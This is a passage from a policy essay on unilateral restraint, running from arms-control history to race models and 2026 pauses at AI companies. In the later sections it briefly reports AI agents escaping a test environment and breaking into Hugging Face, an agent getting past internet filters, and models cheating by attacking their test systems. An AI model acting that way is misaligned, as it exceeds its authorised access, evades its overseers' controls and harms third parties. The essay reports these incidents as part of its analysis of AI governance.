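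In terms of the volunteer's dilemma, the United States gave up very little by volunteering and had a large stake in the outcome. It could still own such missiles, improve them and test them without hitting anything, and the promise didn't cover other ways of attacking satellites, such as jamming. It had already shown, in 1985 and 2008, that it could destroy a satellite. And because it operated more satellites than any other country, it had more to lose from debris.

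More than 30 countries had made the same promise by the end of 2023, but most of them had no missile to test. Besides the United States, only China, India and Russia had destroyed satellites with missiles. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 for a resolution calling on states to make the promise. China and Russia voted against it, and India abstained.

Russia and China objected that the ban would not restrict the weapons themselves. They preferred their own draft treaty against placing weapons in space. They also had less reason than the United States to want a ban. American forces depend heavily on satellites for communication and targeting, so the United States has more to lose than to gain from missiles that can destroy satellites.

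Compliance is much easier to check here than in the other cases. Ground radars can track the debris from a destroyed satellite, and several countries run their own tracking networks. A government could hide its preparations for a test, but it would struggle to hide the result.

### China's condition

China argues that the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals should reduce them first. It repeated this demand in a November 2025 white paper on arms control, which says that those countries have a special responsibility to make drastic, verifiable and irreversible cuts. Other nuclear powers would join when conditions were right.

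Here China, the weaker player, is asking the stronger ones to act, and there is a reasonable argument for it. Outside estimates gave China about 600 warheads at the start of 2025, while Russia and the United States had more than 5,000 each, including retired ones. Either could give up a thousand warheads, more than China's entire arsenal, and still be able to destroy any attacker.

China no longer says how large the cuts must be. In 1982, its foreign minister told the United Nations that the two superpowers should stop testing and producing nuclear weapons and cut their arsenals by half, after which the other nuclear states should join in. Both have since cut their stockpiles by much more than half, but China hasn't joined the reductions, and in recent years it has been building up its own arsenal.

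China can reply that the gap is still enormous and that the other conditions of 1982 were never fully met. But a large state deciding whether to cut further can't tell what it would get in return. If China named a number, the other two could at least test whether China meant it.

China has also held back where stronger states haven't. On the day of its first nuclear test in 1964, it promised never to use nuclear weapons first, which the United States has never done. A country with a small arsenal gives up less by making this promise, since using nuclear weapons first against a much larger nuclear power would be close to suicidal.

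### Do leaders give up only what they can spare?

One explanation for these cases is that leaders hold back first when the thing they give up is worth little to them. The best evidence for this is what they kept. Nixon gave up biological weapons but kept chemical ones in the same decision. Bush withdrew nuclear artillery but kept the bombs that aircraft could carry. The 2022 promise ended one kind of test but did not restrict the missiles themselves. In each case, the government gave up something it could easily do without while keeping something it thought useful.

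The explanation can become circular, though. If we infer that a weapon was worth little from the fact that a state gave it up, no case could count against the explanation. We need evidence of the weapon's value from before the decision, and that evidence can be mixed, as the Joint Chiefs' view of biological weapons was.

Low value also doesn't explain the timing. American nuclear artillery had been of doubtful use for years before 1991, but Bush didn't act until the Moscow coup prompted him. The American promise on anti-satellite tests came five months after the Russian test. The pattern also isn't limited to leading states. Britain abandoned biological weapons before the United States did, and dozens of countries with no means of conducting anti-satellite tests promised not to conduct them.

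Knowing what the leader can spare also does little to predict whether rivals will follow, because that depends on what the capability is worth to them. The Soviet Union matched the withdrawals of 1991, when its own short-range weapons had become a danger to it. It had earlier expanded its biological weapons programme, when its leaders saw promise in the new science. Russia and China refused to join the pledge on anti-satellite tests, which would have limited them more than it limited the United States.

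This evidence comes from very few cases, and they aren't a fair sample. A president who gives up a weapon announces it in a speech, and historians write about it, while a leader who carries on as before may leave only a classified memo, or no record at all if nobody suggested restraint. Looking only at famous acts of restraint therefore makes leaders seem more willing to hold back first than they are.

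A few refusals to hold back are well documented. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet nuclear test, a committee of scientists chaired by Robert Oppenheimer advised the American government not to develop the hydrogen bomb. Most of its members hoped the United States could set an example of restraint. In January 1950, President Truman decided to go ahead. His decision fits the explanation, since officials who favoured the bomb thought it might be decisive in a war.

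Sometimes a weaker state holds back first and the most powerful state declines to follow. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration continued testing, partly because it wanted to develop new warheads, and the Soviet Union resumed in early 1987.

A fairer test would list all the weapons that leading states had or could have built, record how much officials valued each one at the time, and count how many the states gave up before their rivals did. The states probably kept most of the weapons on that list.

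## Can the leading AI developer or state hold back on everyone's behalf?

Restraint in AI means slowing, pausing or withholding development or release when an actor could have proceeded. The leader is the actor with the most capable AI, and followers are the actors behind it. The leader's lead is the time its nearest follower would need to reach the leader's present level.

Restraint is a volunteer's dilemma only if one actor holding back is enough, everyone benefits, and each actor would rather hold back alone than have nobody hold back. How well AI fits these conditions depends on what the actor gives up. The actor could pause the training of more capable models, withhold a finished model, keep a model's weights closed, or pay for safety research and publish it.

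### What can one developer supply alone?

Published safety research fits the volunteer's dilemma best. If one company publishes a reliable way to tell when a model is deceiving its users, every other company can use the method without having paid for the research. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that knowledge about AI spreads easily through papers, software interfaces and researchers who change jobs. This makes trade secrets hard to keep, but it helps a company that wants others to adopt its safety methods.

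Even here, a second volunteer helps, because two research teams will usually find more than one would. In that respect, research is more like the defence spending of Big and Little Atlantis than a rescue from a lake. For the research to help everyone, rivals also have to use the results, and they might not if doing so slows them down.

Keeping weights closed is nearly the opposite case, because everyone able to publish has to hold back. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model and try to strip out its safeguards. If ten developers kept their weights closed to stop a dangerous capability from spreading, an eleventh could still spread it by publishing. The outcome therefore depends on the least careful developer. The leader alone can only delay the spread until a developer that publishes its weights catches up.

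Similarly, withholding a release stops the public from misusing a model only until a rival offers something equally capable. It also does nothing about accidents inside the company, where staff may go on using the model.

But withholding a release may slow rivals. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but Arbel and Tokson argue that the release showed competitors that the approach worked. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1.

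Followers can also train their models on a leading model's answers, which is known as distillation. Arbel and Tokson cite a claim by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, that three Chinese companies did this with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The companies couldn't have done this with a model that outsiders couldn't use.

Pausing the training of more capable models also differs from the volunteer's dilemma in who can volunteer. Any player can in the basic game, but only the leader can slow the frontier (the level of the most capable AI in existence) by pausing. If a follower pauses, the frontier advances as before because the leader is still training.

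Only the leader can help in this case, as if the two non-swimmers at the lake couldn't reach the victim. The players therefore don't need to coordinate on who acts, and there can't be an equilibrium in which the strongest player acts least. The outcome depends on whether the leader thinks the delay it would gain is worth what it would give up by pausing.

### How much delay can a leader buy?

Suppose the leader is four months ahead and pauses for six, while its nearest follower keeps up its usual pace. The frontier stands still for four months, until the follower reaches the leader's level and moves past it. When the leader resumes, it is two months behind. If both then move at the same pace, each further advance comes four months later than it would have without the pause.

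| Length of the leader's pause | Delay to the frontier | Leader's position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | 2 months ahead |
| 4 months | 4 months | level |
| 6 months | 4 months | 2 months behind |
| 12 months | 4 months | 8 months behind |

The leader's pause causes a delay equal to the pause or the lead, whichever is shorter. In the six-month case, the last two months of the pause put the leader behind without adding to the delay.

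Rivals might not keep their usual pace during a pause, though. If they learn as much from the leader as Arbel and Tokson believe, they would have less to copy and would slow down, so the delay could be longer than the lead. But customers, investors and researchers might leave the paused company for its rivals, which would speed those rivals up.

If the nearest follower paused as well, the delay would last until the next one caught up with the leader. Suppose the leader is four months ahead of the second company and seven months ahead of the third. If the first two both stop for a year, the frontier is delayed by seven months, compared with four if only the leader stops.

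### How long are the leads now?

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI reports that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 14-point gap corresponds to roughly a year. The table below uses that rate to convert gaps between scores from spring 2026 into months.

| Company | Model | Released | Score | Months behind the top score |
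|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 159.4 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 156.6 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 156.2 | 2.7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 155.1 | 3.6 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 6.6 |

On these figures, the leading company was only two or three months ahead of the next. Epoch's ranges for GPT-5.5 Pro (156 to 167) and Claude Opus 4.7 (153 to 164) overlap, so we can't be sure which was more capable. Stronger models have come out since then, and Arbel and Tokson say the companies change places on the leaderboards every month. These scores also compare released models, whereas a company that paused training would start from whatever it had in its own laboratory.

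The gap between countries seems to be larger. Epoch AI estimates that from 2023 to about December 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese news outlet, reports a seemingly much smaller gap from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, a 2.7% difference in performance between the top American and Chinese models. This figure and the estimated delay can both be right, because a follower can be within a few percent of the leader and still need months to catch up.

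The gap in months also depends on how you measure it. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that companies release models at intervals and that two models rarely have the same score. Kimi K2.6 came out five months after Gemini 3 Pro, which scored higher, and more than eight months after GPT-5, which scored slightly lower. The true gap was probably between those two figures.

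Since January 2026, the best models with open weights have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. That may be an underestimate, because the average gap in score was 8 points, which would take almost seven months to close at 14 points a year. On either estimate, a leader that keeps its weights closed delays the open publication of an equally capable model by months rather than years.

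A leading company that paused alone could therefore delay progress at the frontier by perhaps two or three months. If the US government could stop every American company, the delay might be closer to seven months, because the nearest competitor would then be a Chinese developer.

### Would a few months be worth having?

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argue against pausing alone in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. They accept that one company could pause immediately, but they think this "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider discussion they believe the world needs. A slowdown could also leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

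The volunteer's dilemma assumes that everyone benefits when someone volunteers. A drowning person is saved whichever bystander goes in, and it doesn't matter which bystander is ahead afterwards. But if the leading AI developer or state holds back and a more reckless rival overtakes it, the change of leader may matter a great deal, so restraint may not benefit everyone.

Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. Such a pause would need several companies in more than one country, so one volunteer wouldn't be enough. Anthropic thinks verification would be hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a company secretly continuing its work might take the lead.

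Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, agrees that one company pausing would accomplish little. He describes a collective action problem in which all the companies would be better off cooperating, but each thinks it should carry on. This is closer to a prisoner's dilemma than a volunteer's dilemma.

Felstead adds that a joint pause might be illegal in the United States. A court could treat it as an agreement between competitors to limit output, which is usually unlawful whatever its purpose. A company that pauses on its own faces little legal risk because it has made no agreement, but he and Anthropic consider this kind of pause the least useful.

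Anthropic's argument is much stronger for long pauses than for short ones. A leader that is four months ahead and pauses for three is still ahead when it resumes, and it has delayed the frontier by three months. But a leader that is only two or three months ahead can pause only very briefly without losing its lead, and it may not know exactly how long it can pause.

One reply to Anthropic is that even a few months could matter if they came at the right moment. Felstead cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that the length of the software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles about every four months. At that rate, a four-month delay would postpone about one doubling.

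That time could help with computer security, for example. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks, and that fixing them quickly enough has become harder than finding them. If attackers got a similar model four months after defenders did, defenders could fix at least some of the flaws first.

Another such moment might come just before AI systems can design their own successors. Anthropic worries that the rare cases of misalignment in today's models, meaning behaviour their developers don't want, could compound as models build new ones. Spending a few months looking for these faults just before that point might be more useful than doing so two years earlier.

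This is a plausible reply, but acting on it would be hard for the leader, which can give up its lead only once. It has to recognise the right moment to delay and still be ahead when that moment comes. Somebody also has to use the delay well, for example by repairing flaws in software.

### Is restraint cheapest for the leader?

If only the leader can slow frontier AI development, it doesn't matter whether a follower would lose less by pausing. But followers can fund safety research too, so it matters who has the lowest cost ratio for that work.

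One argument for the leader holding back is that it can move people from its main product to safety for a while and still be in front, whereas a follower that did so would fall further behind. The leader may also have more to protect. The newspaper Dawn (2026) reports that investors recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion. A disaster that led governments to shut down the industry would destroy more value at Anthropic than at a small rival.

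But the same valuation could make restraint very expensive. Anthropic had also just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and investors would presumably pay less for a company that had stopped improving its main product.

Governments also see military advantages in being first. Arbel and Tokson quote the American AI Action Plan's prediction that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. They also quote the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment".

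Arbel and Tokson themselves think that first place is worth much less than this. They argue that AI competition has no finish line and that customers can switch easily between models. Even AI that improves itself might not produce a lasting lead, because progress would still depend on hardware and electricity. If they are right, a leader gives up less by holding back. But if rivals can catch up easily, a lead is shorter as well as less valuable, so holding back would delay AI development less.

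It isn't clear that leading companies would rather hold back alone than have nobody hold back. Dawn reports that in February 2026 Anthropic weakened its promise to withhold AI that might be dangerous, so the promise no longer applies when a competitor has nearly caught up. Holding back is riskier when a rival is close, because the company could lose its lead, and less useful, because the rival will soon have the same capabilities. If the company would lose more than it gained by holding back alone, it is no longer in a volunteer's dilemma.

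Losing first place can turn the leader into the weak player, as a hypothetical example shows. Companies A and B could each develop a safeguard that prevents an accident harmful to both, and whichever developed it would publish it. The work would take researchers off the company's main product for several months.

A is the leader, and a third company, C, is just behind it but can't develop the safeguard. If A diverts its researchers, C will overtake it. B is far behind both and has no chance of being first.

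| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Stake (loss if the accident happens) | 20 | 10 |
| Cost in lost sales | 6 | 5 |
| Cost ratio, counting only lost sales | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Cost of losing first place | 8 | 0 |
| Cost ratio, counting both costs | 0.7 | 0.5 |

If we count only lost sales, A is the strong player. If we also count the loss of first place, A's cost rises from 6 to 14 and A becomes the weak player. The two companies are equally strong if first place is worth 4 to A. If first place is worth more than 14 to A, A would rather risk the accident than develop the safeguard.

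The result changes if there is no company C and B would overtake A instead. Assume first place is worth 8 to either company, and A stays in front if both work on the safeguard. B now has an extra reason to leave the work to A, because doing so would make B the leader.

With the other numbers unchanged, A should act if there is more than a 50% chance that B won't, while B should act only if the chance that A won't is above 72%. A is still the stronger player in the sense that it has the lower threshold, and it would become the weaker one only if first place were worth more than about 12. So we need to know who would take over first place as well as how much it is worth.

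### Racing when safety costs speed

So far, the followers have taken the same amount of care whatever the leader does. Race models let them cut corners to get ahead.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

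A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable one wins, and its level of safety is

s = Δ/e

where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team. If this comes to more than 1, the leader is completely safe.

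Suppose the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5, so the leader's safety is 0.4. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, which would give it slightly less than a 20% chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, there is a 40% chance of a success worth 0.5 to it, which averages 0.2, so overtaking gains it nothing. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would do better to overtake.

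The formula supports the idea that a lead gives the leader room to be careful, since doubling the lead lets it be twice as careful, up to complete safety. With enmity below 1, the leader can even give up more speed than its lead, because a follower would have to accept a greater risk of disaster to overtake it. In the earlier example of a pause, by contrast, the follower overtook the leader just by continuing as before.

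The formula also suggests a danger in pausing. A leader that uses up its whole lead has none left for the end of the race, and the model gives a safety level of zero when there is no lead. This is not a forecast, because the model doesn't represent time and lets teams trade only safety for speed. But it suggests a leader should consider how much of its lead it will need later.

Armstrong and colleagues find that more enmity between teams makes a disaster more likely, and that adding teams usually does too. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, their formula gives a 67% chance of disaster with two teams and 83% with five. Reducing enmity to 0.5 lowers the figure for two teams to 42%. These percentages depend heavily on the model's assumptions, so the direction of each change is more informative than its size.

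They also find that teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, get a more mixed result when they compare public knowledge of capabilities with each state knowing only its own. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. Public information is less risky than private information unless a small advantage is almost enough to decide the race. If companies are only two or three months apart, learning the size of the gap might therefore do more harm than good.

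In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask when states deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safer. If the rivalry is moderate or the follower is not very capable, the follower doesn't use the technology unless it catches up with the leader. If the rivalry is intense and the follower is closer behind, it cuts corners on safety to try to win, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

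A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a disaster does 1 unit of harm to each state, and a follower that waits is certain to lose the race. If it cuts corners, it has a 20% chance of winning, a 15% chance of causing a disaster, and a 65% chance of losing the race.

If the harm to the follower from losing is 0.3, its expected harm from cutting corners is 0.345, so it does better to wait. If the harm from losing is 0.6, the expected harm from cutting corners is 0.54, so it cuts corners. But if it were so far behind that cutting corners gave it only a 5% chance of winning, the expected harm would be 0.63, and it would wait even with a harm of 0.6 from losing.

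When the leader pauses, its followers get closer, and the effect on safety depends on how far behind they were. A distant follower that had given up hope of winning might get close enough to take risks to win, while an intense rival that was already that close might become more careful once it caught up. We can't say which is more likely between the United States and China without knowing how much each side would hate to lose.

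The model also implies that publishing safety research can make a disaster more likely. In the example, the follower that would lose 0.3 preferred to wait. If new research halved the chance of disaster to 7.5%, it would expect to lose slightly less by cutting corners, about 0.29, than by waiting. It would then cut corners, and the chance that it causes a disaster would rise from zero to 7.5%. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that this kind of response can weaken or reverse the effect of safety improvements when competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies. The follower that would lose 0.6 was already cutting corners, so the research would halve the chance that it causes a disaster.

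In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a bargain in which the follower stays out of one area of technology and the leader shares discoveries from other areas in return. The deal needs no outside enforcement if both sides do better by keeping to it, but when the prize for being first is large, whether it can prevent a race depends on the size of the gap between them. The leader still bears some of the burden of safety by sharing knowledge, but it doesn't have to stop its own work.

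## Have leading AI companies and governments held back first?

In 2026, several companies at or near the frontier delayed training or withheld models. These are the main cases, with the reasons the companies gave:

| Made public | Company | What it held back | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | One kind of training for its latest models, for two weeks | Its agents' attack on another company, and a coming model's hacking ability |
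| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned run of that kind, until 28 August | The same |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments, for several weeks | Alignment and security |
| 15 September | Meta | The launch of a Muse model | Safety and security |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Training and tool use for its most capable models, until it had better safeguards | An agent had got round internet restrictions |
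| 28 September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model's behaviour in internal tests |
| 30 November | Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model, for at least six weeks | More time for security and alignment |

None of the companies stopped all its AI work. One of them had also said in advance when it would hold back.

### A promise that depends on having a lead

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. Earlier versions committed it to keeping its models' risks acceptable whatever other developers did. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February, has an appendix of promises that depend on competitors:

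| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay as needed until it at least matches their reduction of risk |
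| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" is a high bar that requires, roughly, a model that could bring about two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year.

The first promise fits the earlier calculation that a leader's pause delays the frontier only as long as its lead lasts. Anthropic would give up some of its lead but wouldn't knowingly fall behind. The appendix doesn't say how many months make a lead "significant". In spring 2026 the top company was only two or three months ahead on Epoch AI's index. If that doesn't count as significant, the promise has no effect in a race that close.

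Anthropic's second promise is to delay if everyone else is already being careful, which is nearly the reverse of volunteering. This makes sense if one careless developer can undo the others' safety work.

Anthropic has not promised to delay in a close race against a rival whose safeguards are weak or unknown. That may be the most likely situation, and Anthropic thinks that pausing alone in it could make the world less safe. Anthropic also decides for itself which situation it is in, and says it often won't have enough information to be sure.

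*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports a further reason for the change. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to admit it. This is a fair point, but the new policy has a similar weakness, since a company that wants to avoid a delay now has an incentive to believe its rivals are close behind.

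A commenter in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online discussion of the change, objects that Anthropic presented the old policy as unconditional, and could have said so if it had always meant to hold back only when others did. The objection matters for any later promise because rivals and governments have now seen the company drop one when the race got closer. The version that took effect in July still has an appendix on competitors.

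### Stopping after an attack

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by stopping its frontier models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then restored these abilities one workload at a time.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a longer slowdown. For two weeks, the company had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards) on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI said it slowed down because of the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

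OpenAI was a leading company at the time, though not clearly the leader. It had the top score on Epoch's index in the spring, and Astra was stronger than anything it had released. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's decision may have been the first time a frontier company committed to slowing one of its own models because of its cyberattack capabilities.

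We don't know what the slowdown cost. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) put the computing used to investigate the attack at $4 million to $15 million. That estimate doesn't include the cost of the pause itself.

The new monitoring continually uses computing power, about 20% as much as the activity it covers by OpenAI's estimate. A rival that monitors less can use that computing power to develop its next model.

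The pause was short relative to the pace of research. At Epoch's rate of 14 points a year, two weeks of progress is about half a point, far less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. OpenAI probably lost less than two weeks of progress because other research continued.

On 1 September, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had restarted the large run four days earlier. It now rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level of concern, but judged the safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after first warning about it, and limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

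OpenAI did some safety work during the delay. It set up difficult tasks in which a model could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. In another test, Astra rejected 91.5% of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, up from 59%. These are OpenAI's own tests, and the company credits Astra's behaviour partly to long-running research, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the delay.

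The next pause came within weeks. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in training got past a filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) says that OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits.

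Other companies held back over the same period, but they don't seem to have been following OpenAI. After less serious incidents of its own, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

*Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg cited Meta's delay while implying that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. Meta was more than three months behind the leader in the spring, according to Epoch's figures, so its delay didn't slow the frontier.

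### Asking everyone to slow down

While the companies were dealing with their own incidents, many of their employees published a statement on 28 July, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for a way to slow down together. The list of signatures that akrolsmir (2026) copied that day in *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 people, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

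Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, if that became necessary. They didn't ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they didn't want a pause.

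The statement's signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories said competitive pressure kept any one company from slowing down alone. They therefore left restraint to a future agreement and asked neither the leader nor the followers to hold back first.

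Amodei (2026) went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argues that AI's growing role in building its own successors, together with the Hugging Face attack, made it necessary to slow the improvement of AI models. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers use the time well.

His plan has three steps, and Anthropic committed to only the first, which is to let outside evaluators work inside the company permanently to check its safety practices and report incidents. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without the company's editorial control.

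The other two steps depend on other companies and governments. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Amodei says this would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He also insists that a slowdown mustn't let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

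Altman replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) quotes him calling the evaluators "a great idea" and promising that OpenAI would do the same. His reply was the quickest case of one company matching another that year. But letting evaluators in doesn't itself slow anyone down, and Altman was promising to do it later.

Evaluators could still make a later slowdown easier. Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat* recounts a Bloomberg report, published the day before the essay appeared, that Altman told his staff OpenAI was open to slowing down but worried that competitors wouldn't coordinate. If each company would slow down as long as the others did, they mainly need a way to check on one another, which evaluators would provide. If a company would rather carry on while its rivals slowed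 down, evaluators could catch it, but somebody would still have to make it stop.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make the risks worse, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Karpf also notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

### A delay without an accident

Anthropic's next step was the clearest case of a company slowing down without an emergency. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January 2027. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, when it learns from a huge body of data.

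According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic delayed pretraining its next AI model by at least six weeks so it could better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Smaller research projects continued, and the company said it would wait longer if its safeguards weren't good enough by January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from model development to safety and related work, and was moving more than a hundred others.

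La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that neither a security incident nor a credible worry that one had happened caused the delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the plan, reports that Anthropic was also holding back the general release of new frontier models until it got better at spotting misuse.

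Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The spring figures support him, since six weeks is about 60% of the 2.3 months by which Google then trailed OpenAI. But six weeks is only about a fifth of the seven months by which Chinese models trailed American ones on average. A six-week delay to pretraining also needn't delay the finished model by six weeks, since the smaller projects may make the later training quicker.

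If the leading American companies were that close, Anthropic probably had no clear evidence of the kind of lead that would commit it to a delay under its policy. So it seems to have held back more than it had promised.

Anthropic also began testing a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, the company may use the model for safety and security research, but not for research to improve the next generation. This gives people time to study the model before Anthropic uses it to help build its successor.

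Anthropic is accepting a two-week wait on its own, less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone. Two weeks is about a ninth of METR's four-month doubling time, while 60 to 90 days is between half and three-quarters of it. Even two weeks overstates what Anthropic gives up, because it can keep using older models during the wait.

The waiting period is one of five measures Amodei wants in legislation. Companies would also have to assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally, or releasing it. They would have to accept outside testing and permanent evaluators. Governments could stop the training or release of models that lacked adequate safeguards.

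Anthropic's CEO still opposes a full stop. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes him calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, replied that slowing down wasn't enough and that the law should ban AI too powerful for humans to control. By contrast, the founder of an AI start-up complained in Freedom Bunker that rules aimed at companies with large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and shut out newcomers.

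It is too early to tell whether competitors will follow. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, before the announcement, so those releases weren't a response to it.

### What governments did

The US government has held back AI models while refusing to slow down AI. Nolan reports that in the two months before the July statement, Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and limit who could use which version, after officials decided that its capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's models.

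These measures restricted who could use finished models but did not stop the companies from training better ones. They show that a government can make a leading company hold back at short notice, but not that the government would accept slower development.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a slower pace of AI development in September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him as saying that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. In a volunteer's dilemma, a player who believes nobody else will act would step in, but Bessent draws the opposite conclusion from that belief. He thinks China would overtake the United States if it paused, and that this would be worse than carrying on.

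President Trump took the same position at the end of September, when he promised never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*). A few days earlier, after he met Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Reuters and other outlets. These could make a later agreement easier to reach, but they don't require either country to hold back.

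China asks the stronger side to cut its nuclear arsenal first, and it might make the same argument about AI. The United States would then have to slow down before China did, which Bessent rules out. The argument would be weaker for AI, because the United States could cut its nuclear arsenal and still be far ahead of China, while a seven-month pause would erase a seven-month lead in AI.

### Who was leading?

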